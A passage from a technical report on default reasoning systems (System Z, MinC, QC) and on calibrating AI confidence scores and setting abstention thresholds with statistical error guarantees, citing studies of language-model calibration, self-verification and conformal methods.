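As the minimum rose from 0.50 to 0.99, the share of System Z's bounds that were too high doubled, while the average distance for its added conclusions halved. Both can happen because better starting rules produce higher bounds. Two rules at 0.60 give a bound of 0.20. If the conclusion's true probability is 0.50, the bound is correct but off by 0.30. A rule at 0.995 gives a bound of 0.995 for a subgroup, and if the true probability there is 0.985, the bound is wrong but off by only 0.01. Thorn and Schurz make the same point with an imaginary oracle that always overstates probabilities by 0.0001, which would be useful even though it is never exactly right.

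More reliable rules also leave less room for a subgroup to differ from the whole. At most 1% of the cases covered by a rule at 0.99 can be exceptions, so the rule must hold in at least 98% of any subgroup that contains half of those cases. A rule at 0.50 could fail in every case in a subgroup of that size.

A count of overstated bounds doesn't measure how far off they are. At a minimum of 0.99, MinC had 1,632 more conclusions than System Z and exactly 1,632 more overstated bounds. QC had 16,904 more conclusions than MinC and 16,904 more overstated bounds. Both sets of additions thus had one more overstated bound for each extra conclusion, but MinC's were off by 0.18 on average and QC's by 0.53, which is much worse than guessing.

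An average distance can also hide large errors. System Z's average of 0.11 could mean that every bound was off by about that much, or that nine in ten were off by 0.01 and the tenth by almost 1. The second case would be far more dangerous in a system that gives advice, and the published averages do not show which is closer to the truth.

### What the 2015 study leaves open

The number of conclusions fell as the threshold on rules became stricter, but the study did not measure how much coverage is lost when a stricter threshold removes rules. Every run began with four rules, whatever the minimum, whereas a designer who raises the threshold on an existing collection of 1,000 rules may be left with 50. The loss of coverage could then be much greater than the table suggests, or much smaller if the discarded rules were mostly redundant.

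The numbers fell for a different reason, probably because highly reliable rules tend to have less informative conclusions. In these imaginary worlds, a rule of the form "if a, then b" has a 50% chance of reaching a probability of 0.50, while "if a, then b and c" has about a 15% chance. At 0.99, the chances are 1% and about 0.005%. Rules with joint conclusions support many further inferences, but hardly any such rules were available to choose when the required minimum probability was high.

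A conclusion with an overstated bound can still be right in most cases. With four starting rules at 0.99 or above, no bound can be lower than 0.96. System Z's added conclusions were off by 0.11 on average, so their average true probability must have been at least 0.85. Most of them would therefore be right in most of the cases they covered, even though their stated bounds were usually too high. That might satisfy a designer with a threshold of 0.80, but not one who had promised 0.95.

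Finally, the systems had the exact probability of every starting rule. A designer working from estimates would face sampling errors in addition to any overstatement from inheritance.

### Orderly worlds and betting scores

The random distributions in the earlier studies were moderately disorderly, so Thorn and Schurz controlled for entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible cases. With 16 cases, entropy is 4 when all are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. It is 2 when four cases are equally likely and the rest are impossible, and Thorn and Schurz regard anything lower as unrealistically orderly. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of seven entropy levels, with three starting rules at 0.90 or above. The table shows the average scores per conclusion for System Z's additions to System P at five of these levels.

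| Entropy | Conclusions added per run | Bounds that were too high | ACG | sPIR | Betting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.0 | 81% | 0.236 | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| 3.0 | 23.2 | 69% | 0.191 | 0.159 | 0.056 |
| 2.0 | 35.2 | 70% | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| 1.0 | 40.2 | 74% | −0.018 | −0.099 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 41.5 | 76% | −0.060 | −0.155 | 0.089 |

In very orderly, low-entropy worlds, the accuracy scores fall while the betting score rises. A few cases have nearly all the probability in these worlds, so a class such as birds may be almost entirely female. The rule that birds fly then reflects how females behave, and its reliability is a poor guide to the few males. Inheritance goes badly wrong for males, but a bettor seldom encounters one and so seldom loses money on them.

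The overstatements also grow as entropy falls. If System Z's correct bounds averaged about 0.9, the sPIR scores imply that its overstated bounds were too high by about 0.17 on average at an entropy of 3 and by about 0.49 at 0.5. Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Thorn and Schurz's *Ampliative Inference Under Varied Entropy Levels* reports nearly the same scores from an earlier version of the experiment with looser control on entropy.

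QC's additions had negative ACG and sPIR scores at every entropy level, and betting scores of zero or slightly less. In the 2013 study, which did not control entropy, they often had positive betting scores, but Thorn and Schurz compared them with guesses that ignored the starting rules. One method assigned a bound of 1/2 to any rule with a single conclusion, 1/4 to one with two joint conclusions and 1/8 to one with three. These guesses scored about 0.02 on average, more than QC's additions and less than System Z's, so QC's positive scores came from making additional inferences at all rather than from using the starting rules well.

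### How far the results favour System Z

Schurz and Thorn conclude that people should draw System Z's conclusions as well as System P's, but that QC infers too much. The case against QC is strong, since the conclusions it adds did badly on measures with different biases, including one that the experimenters chose partly to favour QC.

The case for System Z over System P depends more on the scoring. Abstaining scores zero under sPIR, and System Z's additions scored between 0.03 and 0.16 per conclusion in worlds with an entropy between 2 and 3.5. But sPIR subtracts only 0.2 for a bound of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, while it adds 0.9 for a correct bound of 0.9. Tripling the penalty for overstatement would make even the best of those scores negative, and many users would consider a false assurance of reliability bad enough to justify at least that penalty.

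The betting score has a different weakness in that it gives little weight to rare conditions. This suits a gambler who faces similar stakes on every ticket, but it suits a hospital less well, since an inherited rule about a rare drug reaction may seldom apply but do great harm when it does.

MinC is less useful than its treatment of penguins suggests. Thorn and colleagues call it promising because its additions had positive average ACG scores at every minimum probability set for the starting rules. With starting rules at 0.90 or above, however, that average was only 0.003, so the extra bounds were barely closer to the truth than random guesses. The additions were also few, about 4% of System Z's total. The 2013 study suggested that any system better than Z would be somewhat bolder than Z and much less bold than QC. MinC fits that description, but these results do not show that it is better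 than Z.

Thorn and Schurz suggest lowering the bounds on System Z's added conclusions by an amount that depends on the entropy, but they leave the method to future work. People may already reason in a similar way. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* discusses a proposal by the psychologists Christina Gagné and Thomas Spalding that people expect a subcategory to be somewhat similar to its category and somewhat different. This would explain why people are less confident that a category's typical properties apply to a subcategory. This habit can lead to errors, since some people accept that all sofas have a backrest but reject the claim that all handmade sofas do.

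Until someone has tested such a correction, a designer can use System Z to propose conclusions and then look for evidence about each subgroup. Records of the subgroup are best, but if there are none, its size may be enough. With a threshold of 0.90, a rule at 0.99 is safe to apply to any subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of its cases, while a rule at 0.95 is safe only for subgroups that make up at least half. For smaller subgroups, the conclusion remains a default assumption, and the system should label it as one so that later steps do not treat its bound as guaranteed.

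## Checking that confidence scores match actual accuracy

The simulations of System Z supplied the exact probability of every starting rule. In practice, a system usually has only a confidence score, such as a classifier's output or a percentage a language model gives with its answer. Before applying a threshold to the score, the designer should check on a held-out set whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, and whether the scores match actual accuracy.

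### Ranking and calibration

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example showing that a confidence score can rank right answers above wrong ones without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets five right. A score that gives every right answer 0.75 and every wrong answer 0.25 ranks the answers perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because answers at 0.75 are always right. A score that gives all ten answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because half of them are right, but it does not rank them.

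If the designer wants the system to answer half the questions, only the ranking of the confidence scores matters. With the 0.75/0.25 score, the system answers the five questions it gets right. With 0.5 on everything, it has to pick five at random and makes 2.5 errors on average.

A cost-based threshold also needs calibrated scores. At a break-even probability of 0.9, the system declines all ten questions with either score. This is a mistake with the 0.75/0.25 score, because five of the answers are certain to be right, but it is the best decision with the constant score, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

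A model can estimate its overall success rate accurately and still misjudge which problems it can solve. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to predict, before answering, whether they could solve a problem. One version of Qwen3-4B predicted success on 82.4% of maths problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its predictions were right, whereas predicting success every time would have been right for 81.8% of the problems.

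The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The scores in the 100-case example from the start of the report are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC is only 0.74 because 18 of the right answers share the lowest score with 12 of the wrong ones.

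### Reliability diagrams and scoring rules

To check calibration, a designer can sort cases into bands by score and compare each band's average score with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, and if the scores are calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the bands' scores and their accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

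In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one and then tried to prove or disprove it. It resolved 9 of the 87 problems that remained after the researchers removed those that were unclear, already solved or badly transcribed.

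| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513, so the estimates were too inaccurate to use as probabilities, but they ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or above, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for 17 problems could sensibly start with the highest-rated ones, but someone who attempted only problems with a real 75% chance of success should not have trusted the ratings. The AUROC is a rough estimate because it is based on only nine successes, some of them from closely related proofs.

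ECE depends on the choice of bands. Suppose a system gives ten answers a score of 0.82, and all ten are right. It gives ten others a score of 0.98, and eight are right. A single band from 0.8 to 1 has an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so the ECE is zero. If the band is split at 0.9, each half has a gap of 0.18, so the ECE is 0.18. Bands can also be too narrow. If ten answers have scores very close to 0.80 and eight are right, the ECE is about zero with one band but about 0.32 with a separate band for each answer.

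Smoothed versions of ECE don't need bands, but they share its more serious flaw of sometimes giving a better result to a less useful score. In the ten-question example, the constant score has an ECE of zero, while the more useful score, which ranks perfectly, has an ECE of 0.25.

A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The best known is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

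q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so calibrated confidence scores lower the Brier score. The term q(1 − q) is small when q is near 0 or 1, so confidence scores that separate likely successes from likely failures also lower it. In the ten-question example, the Brier score is 0.0625 for the confidence score that ranks perfectly and 0.25 for the constant one. ChatGPT's estimates on the conjectures had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 0.5 every time.

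ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 language models on 200 questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Because the Brier score mixes calibration with other things, a designer who wants to know why a score is bad still needs the reliability diagram.

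### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If a confidence score ranks predictions well but is badly calibrated, the designer can correct its values with a standard method such as temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

Temperature scaling works on logits, the numbers from which many classifiers and language models calculate probabilities. The model exponentiates the logit of each option and divides by the total for all options. The designer then:

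1. sets aside a held-out set;
2. divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, and recalculates the probabilities;
3. chooses the T that gives the correct answers in the held-out set the highest total log-probability;
4. uses that T for all new cases.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two options, and on every held-out case the logit of its chosen option is 3 higher than the other. It therefore gives each choice a probability of 0.95, but only 75% of its choices are right. The best temperature is 2.73, because dividing the lead of 3 by 2.73 gives 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. On a new case with a lead of 1, the same temperature lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.59.

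Temperature scaling never changes which option is most likely, but with three or more options it can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the leading option's logit on one question is 1.5 above one rival's and 10 above two others', which gives it a probability of 0.82. On another question, the leader's logit is 3 above those of all three rivals, and its probability is 0.87. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.67 and 0.60, so the order reverses. This cannot happen with only two options, because a bigger lead always means a higher probability.

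These changes in ranking are usually small and aren't always improvements. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, fitted temperatures for five small language models on two sets of questions. The largest change in AUROC was a fall from 0.611 to 0.586. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling made image classifiers better calibrated but hardly improved their accuracy at a given coverage. Averaging five independently trained networks, which can reorder cases more freely, helped most.

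Isotonic regression uses only the scores and the record of right and wrong answers. The designer:

1. sorts the held-out cases by score and finds the share of right answers at each score;
2. looks for neighbouring scores where the higher one has the lower share;
3. merges those neighbours and gives both their combined share;
4. repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises, then uses them as the new scores.

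| Original score | Cases | Right answers | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two cases, but it can tie them. A designer who wants to answer 20 of these 40 cases would have to choose at random among the cases tied at 0.70 or go back to the original scores. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) argues that order-preserving repairs cannot improve AUROC. Ties are an exception if each tied pair counts as half correct. Here they raise AUROC from 0.65 to 0.68, because answers at 0.7 were right more often than answers at 0.8. With ten cases at each score, that reversal may be due to chance.

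Temperature scaling fits a single number, so it needs little data, but it can't correct scores that are too high on some cases and too low on others. Isotonic regression can, but it easily fits noise. If the five highest-scoring held-out cases are all correct, it gives every later case in that range a score of 1, although five successes out of five only support a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.55 on accuracy. Neither method guarantees a limit on errors. That requires a separate procedure.

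### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. These probabilities provide one of several possible confidence scores.

| Source | How the system gets a score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Access to those probabilities |
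| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number, or rate its use of words such as "probably" | Only the model's text |
| Agreement among samples | Generate several answers and measure how often they match | Several times the computation |
| Self-verification | Ask the model whether its answer is correct | A second query |
| Internal activations | Train a classifier on the model's internal values to predict whether the answer is right | Access to the model's internals and labelled cases |

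Token probabilities reflect wording and length as well as truth. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.35. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 here.

Tao and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. A score based on hedging words had the best average AUROC and ECE, by roughly 10%. However, the separate model that rated the hedging gave low confidence to small models' replies that ignored the instructions. Many of those replies were wrong, so part of the advantage may come from detecting bad formatting. They also found little or no correlation between ECE and AUROC across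 models, so a designer has to measure both.

A model's stated confidence is convenient to use but often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. On questions where stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance, classifiers that used the models' internal activations reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. The activations therefore contained information about errors that the stated confidence did not.

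Subramani and colleagues tested an activation-based confidence score on six models and three tasks. On MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, the score cut a smoothed version of ECE from 0.17 to 0.07, but recalibrating the raw token probability did equally well. The activation-based score was more useful for decisions on a task in which models call software tools. Averaged over thresholds, it achieved 87% of the best possible value, compared with 78% for recalibrated token probabilities and 53% for raw ones. For summaries of scientific papers, activations added almost nothing to recalibration.

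Measuring agreement among several sampled answers takes more computation than scoring a single answer, and may not be much more accurate. Yang and colleagues measured how well several scores predicted whether Qwen3-4B could solve maths problems, using macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, scored 0.75. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 with about a fifth of the computation.

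Training can improve these scores, though less reliably on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a training method on a score that combined agreement with stated confidence. The ECE fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions like those in training, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on other kinds of questions. No source of confidence is best everywhere. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons disagree, and finds that the best source can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same.

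### When self-verification helps

Phalod's May 2026 study shows how much the task matters. It used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The system chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, then asked the same model whether that answer was correct. The confidence score was the probability of "True" as opposed to "False".

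Phalod compared self-verification with two scores that need no second query, one from the average log-probability per token and one from the total. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-verification | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
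| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification ranked answers best for both Qwen models and Phi-2. With an error limit of 10%, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the questions using self-verification, 33% using the total and 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, self-verification ranked answers worse than the total did for every model. With the same error limit, Qwen-7B could answer 0.3% of the questions using self-verification and 12% using the total. TinyLlama's wrong answers tended to get higher self-verification scores than its right ones (AUROC 0.363).

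Phalod suggests that a model may be able to detect a slip in its reasoning but not a misconception it shares, but notes that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The method of choosing answers may also have made self-verification look better than it is on ARC-Challenge. Only 60% of Qwen-7B's chosen answers were right, and the error rates imply that choosing by total log-probability gave more right answers. Some of the errors that self-verification caught may therefore have come from the scoring method rather than from what the model had learned. All five models are small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

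On ARC-Challenge, self-verification made Qwen-7B's confidence scores better at ranking answers but worse calibrated. AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886, while ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.239. A designer could use the self-verification score to choose which half of the questions to answer, but should recalibrate it before comparing it with a break-even probability.

### Errors that pass a high threshold

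A strict threshold does not catch errors that have the highest confidence scores. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, three times each. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition it saw only the relevant documents, and in the other it had to search a full archive. The table shows what a threshold of 90 would have done for two of the models.

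| Model | Documents | Accuracy with no threshold | Coverage at 90 | Accuracy at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 89.4% | 79% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Full archive | 77.9% | 66% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 82.9% | 100% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Full archive | 78.9% | 96% | 81.4% |

When the models received only the relevant documents, the threshold would have removed 8 of Fable 5's 13 errors but none of GPT-5.6-sol's 21. Recalibration would have lowered GPT-5.6-sol's scores to about 0.83, so at a threshold of 0.90 the system would have declined every question without distinguishing the 21 errors from the correct answers.

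The exact number of confident errors is uncertain because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers that used an unexpected format. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full archive had a confidence of at least 80, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%.

Checking whether answers agree can catch some confident errors, but not a mistake that a model makes every time. Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, which limits how much comparing their answers helps. Sánchez recommends linking each claim to a source document that a person can check.

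### Poor calibration within a subgroup

Good average calibration can hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Suppose a system gives a confidence score of 0.80 to 100 answers about medicines, and 80 are right. Eighty of the answers concern common drugs, of which 70 are right (87.5%), and 20 concern rare drugs, of which only 10 are right (50%). If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining scores 0, the break-even probability is 0.75. Because 0.80 is above that threshold, the system answers every question and gains 80 − 60 = 20 points. Declining the questions about rare drugs would raise the gain to 70 − 30 = 40.

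Temperature scaling and isotonic regression applied to the score alone can't fix this, because all 100 answers have the same score. Recalibrating the two groups separately gives scores of 0.875 and 0.50. This also improves the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

How well a model's confidence scores track its accuracy can depend on the type of question. Tao and colleagues found that the AUROC of the hedging score was over 10% higher in subjects such as maths and physics than in subjects such as law and history. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Averaging over all the questions would partly cancel these opposite errors.

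The designer should therefore draw a reliability diagram for each group that matters, choosing the groups in advance if possible. If the true accuracy for rare drugs were 80%, the chance of getting 10 or fewer right answers in 20 would be only about 0.3%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation unless the designer found the group by searching through many. To find groups nobody thought of, the designer can train a second model to predict errors from the details of each case. Rabanser and Papernot explain that if this model predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the score is missing something that distinguishes good answers from bad.

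Differences between groups also mean that a change in the mix of questions can break average calibration. If questions about rare drugs rose from a fifth of the total to half after deployment, accuracy at a score of 0.80 would fall to 69%, even though the system was no worse at answering either kind of question.

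## Setting the threshold from data with a limit on errors

Recalibration does not guarantee a limit on errors. A designer who needs such a limit can use the confidence score only to rank cases, then check on a held-out set how far down the ranking the system can answer before it makes too many errors.

### Choosing a threshold from a held-out set

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe the procedure for language models, though it works for any system with a confidence score:

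1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, α, and the acceptable chance, δ, of ending up with a threshold whose true risk is above α.
2. Run the system on a held-out set, and record each confidence score and whether the answer was right.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most α, use the one that accepts the most cases. If there are none, abstain on everything.

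The bound in step 3 is the exact binomial bound from rule selection, applied to errors instead of successes. It is the error rate at which the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, would be exactly δ.

Suppose a threshold accepts 59 held-out cases, and the system gets them all right. If its true selective risk were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 5%. With 58 cases, the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. For 4 errors in 200 cases, the bound is the value of b that solves

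(1 − b)²⁰⁰ + 200b(1 − b)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900b²(1 − b)¹⁹⁸ + 1,313,400b³(1 − b)¹⁹⁷ + 64,684,950b⁴(1 − b)¹⁹⁶ = 0.05.

The solution is about 0.045. The observed error rate is 2%, but the designer can guarantee only 4.5%.

The 95% confidence level is the chance of drawing a held-out set that gives a valid bound, not the reliability of any single answer. Raising it takes relatively few extra cases. If none of the accepted cases is wrong, a 5% limit on the error rate requires 59 of them at 95% confidence and 135 at 99.9%.

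The guarantee assumes that the held-out cases are a random sample of the cases the system will face, and that the designer fixed the confidence score before seeing the held-out labels. This kind of control works whatever the quality of the model, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, but a poor model answers fewer cases.

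### Why trying many thresholds breaks the bound

Suppose a designer has 500 held-out cases, sets both α and δ at 5%, and considers four thresholds.

| Cases accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 400 | 18 | 4.5% | 6.6% |

A designer who considered only the observed error rates would pick the last threshold, because 4.5% is within the limit. This is a common mistake. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated it with 200 held-out cases and a 5% limit. The error rate at the chosen threshold exceeded the limit on new cases in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the overall error rate. Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among options written by the user. Thresholds based on observed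 accuracy failed to reliably achieve the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that used corrected bounds never failed.

The upper bound is better but, as with rules, too optimistic when the designer tries several thresholds and keeps whichever passes. Suppose the score is useless among the most confident cases, so the true risk is just above 5% at each of four thresholds. The thresholds accept 59, 93, 124 and 153 held-out cases, and pass if at most 0, 1, 2 and 3 of those cases are errors, respectively. Each threshold has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 10.6%.

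The designer can fix this with the Bonferroni correction, which requires each of the four thresholds to pass at 1.25% instead of 5%. In the 500-case example, this raises the bound for 4 errors in 200 from 4.5% to 5.5%, so only the strictest threshold still passes and the system answers 20% of cases.

Fixed-sequence testing often allows more answers. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the risk is too high. A threshold passes if the data reject that hypothesis. The designer fixes the order of the tests in advance, usually starting with the strictest threshold, runs each test at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. In the example, the first two thresholds pass and the third fails, so the system uses the second and answers 40% of cases. No correction for multiple tests is needed because the procedure can return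 an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

However, an early failure ends the search. If the strictest threshold accepts only 40 cases, it can't pass a 5% limit at 95% confidence even with no errors, so the system would never test the others. In an experiment with a 15% limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore skipped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 held-out cases. They also allow several starting points, dividing δ among them.

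An earlier method, from Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), needs fewer tests because it searches for the best threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. This takes about log₂ n tests for n held-out cases, or 13 for 5,000 cases, so they divide δ by 13 rather than by 5,000. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of images. With 99.9% confidence, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% when the classifier answered 85% of the test images, or at most 1% when it answered 79%.

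Even people who know about the correction can easily omit it. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with δ divided by the number of thresholds. In their experiments they use the full δ, on the grounds that they are doing fixed-sequence testing, but their algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes. Their proof does not cover this search at the full δ. With a 10% limit on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the average error rates of seven language models were still between 7.1% and 9.2%. But for a typical model, the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points across random splits of the data, so some splits probably exceeded the limit. Chance variation in the test questions accounts for part of that spread.

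### The cost of a loose bound

Some methods replace the exact binomial bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound equal to the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/2k), where k is the number of accepted cases. This formula is simple and valid, but it is much looser than the exact bound when errors are rare. This table shows how many accepted cases a threshold needs if none of them is an error. The last two columns correct for 100 candidate thresholds.

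| Limit on selective risk | One threshold, exact bound | 100 thresholds, exact bound | 100 thresholds, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 73 | about 380 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 | about 1,520 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 | about 38,000 |

Zhou and Wang point out that with 200 held-out cases and their correction, Hoeffding's inequality cannot guarantee a 10% limit even for a perfect detector. In their simulations, the exact bound never led to a threshold whose error rate exceeded the limit, but it also reduced coverage. In one setting, the error rate across all cases was 10%, the same as the limit, so a system that answered everything would have just met it. With the exact bound, the system answered only 54.5% of cases on average. A designer with more labelled cases would lose less coverage.

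### Three kinds of guarantee

Methods that "control risk" can guarantee quite different things.

A limit on selective risk applies only to the answers the system gives. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method guarantees such a limit. Learn then Test can also guarantee it, along with limits on many other kinds of loss.

Abstentions do not count as errors under a limit on errors over all cases. In the 100-case example from the start of the report, a threshold of 0.75 gives 8 expected errors in 70 answers. That is 8% of all cases but 11.4% of the answers, so the system would meet a 10% limit on the first measure but not on the second. Even a system that answers one case in ten and is always wrong meets a 10% limit over all cases. This limit may suit an operator who pays for each error, but a user who receives an answer needs the limit on selective risk.

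Conformal risk control can provide the limit over all cases. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) choose the least cautious setting that would still meet the limit if the held-out set had one more case with the worst possible loss. With 99 held-out cases and a 10% limit, the system can lower its threshold as long as it gives at most nine wrong answers on those cases, because (9 + 1)/100 is 10%. The method works because the new case is equally likely to occupy any position among the 100. It also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any case. Wrong answers over all cases meet this condition because raising the threshold only turns answers into abstentions.

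Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, guarantees that a set of answers usually contains the right one. For each held-out question, the designer records how poorly the model rated the right answer. With 99 questions and a 10% limit on misses, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest of these values. For a new question, the system lists every answer that the model rates no worse than the cut-off. When the system is uncertain, it lists more answers instead of abstaining. A related method drops individual claims from a long answer.

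The guarantee for such sets doesn't apply to the answers of a system that answers only when the set contains a single answer and otherwise abstains. Suppose that 90 of 100 sets contain the right answer. If 20 of the sets have a single answer, and these include all 10 sets that lack the right answer, half of the answers the system gives would be wrong.

Learn then Test limits the chance that an unlucky held-out set produces a bad threshold, while conformal risk control limits only the average loss across held-out sets. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a model to miss an average of 10% of the tumour pixels in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits, it missed 9.87% on average with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the rate must have exceeded 10% in many individual splits. A hospital that sets its threshold once might reasonably want the stronger guarantee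 of Learn then Test.

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Selective risk | With confidence 1 − δ in the chosen threshold |
| Learn then Test | Selective risk or another chosen loss | With confidence 1 − δ in the chosen threshold |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss over all cases, if caution never increases it | On average over held-out sets |
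| Conformal prediction | The chance that a set misses the right answer | On average over held-out sets |

### Limiting selective risk on average

A guarantee on average selective risk would be weaker than the one Learn then Test gives, but it might allow more answers. Conformal risk control cannot provide it directly, because selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold changes. Suppose each wrong answer scores 1 − α, each right answer −α and each abstention 0. The selective risk is then at most α exactly when the expected score is zero or less. If α is 20%, lowering the threshold adds 0.8 to the total score for each new wrong answer and subtracts 0.2 for each new right one, so the total can cross zero several times.

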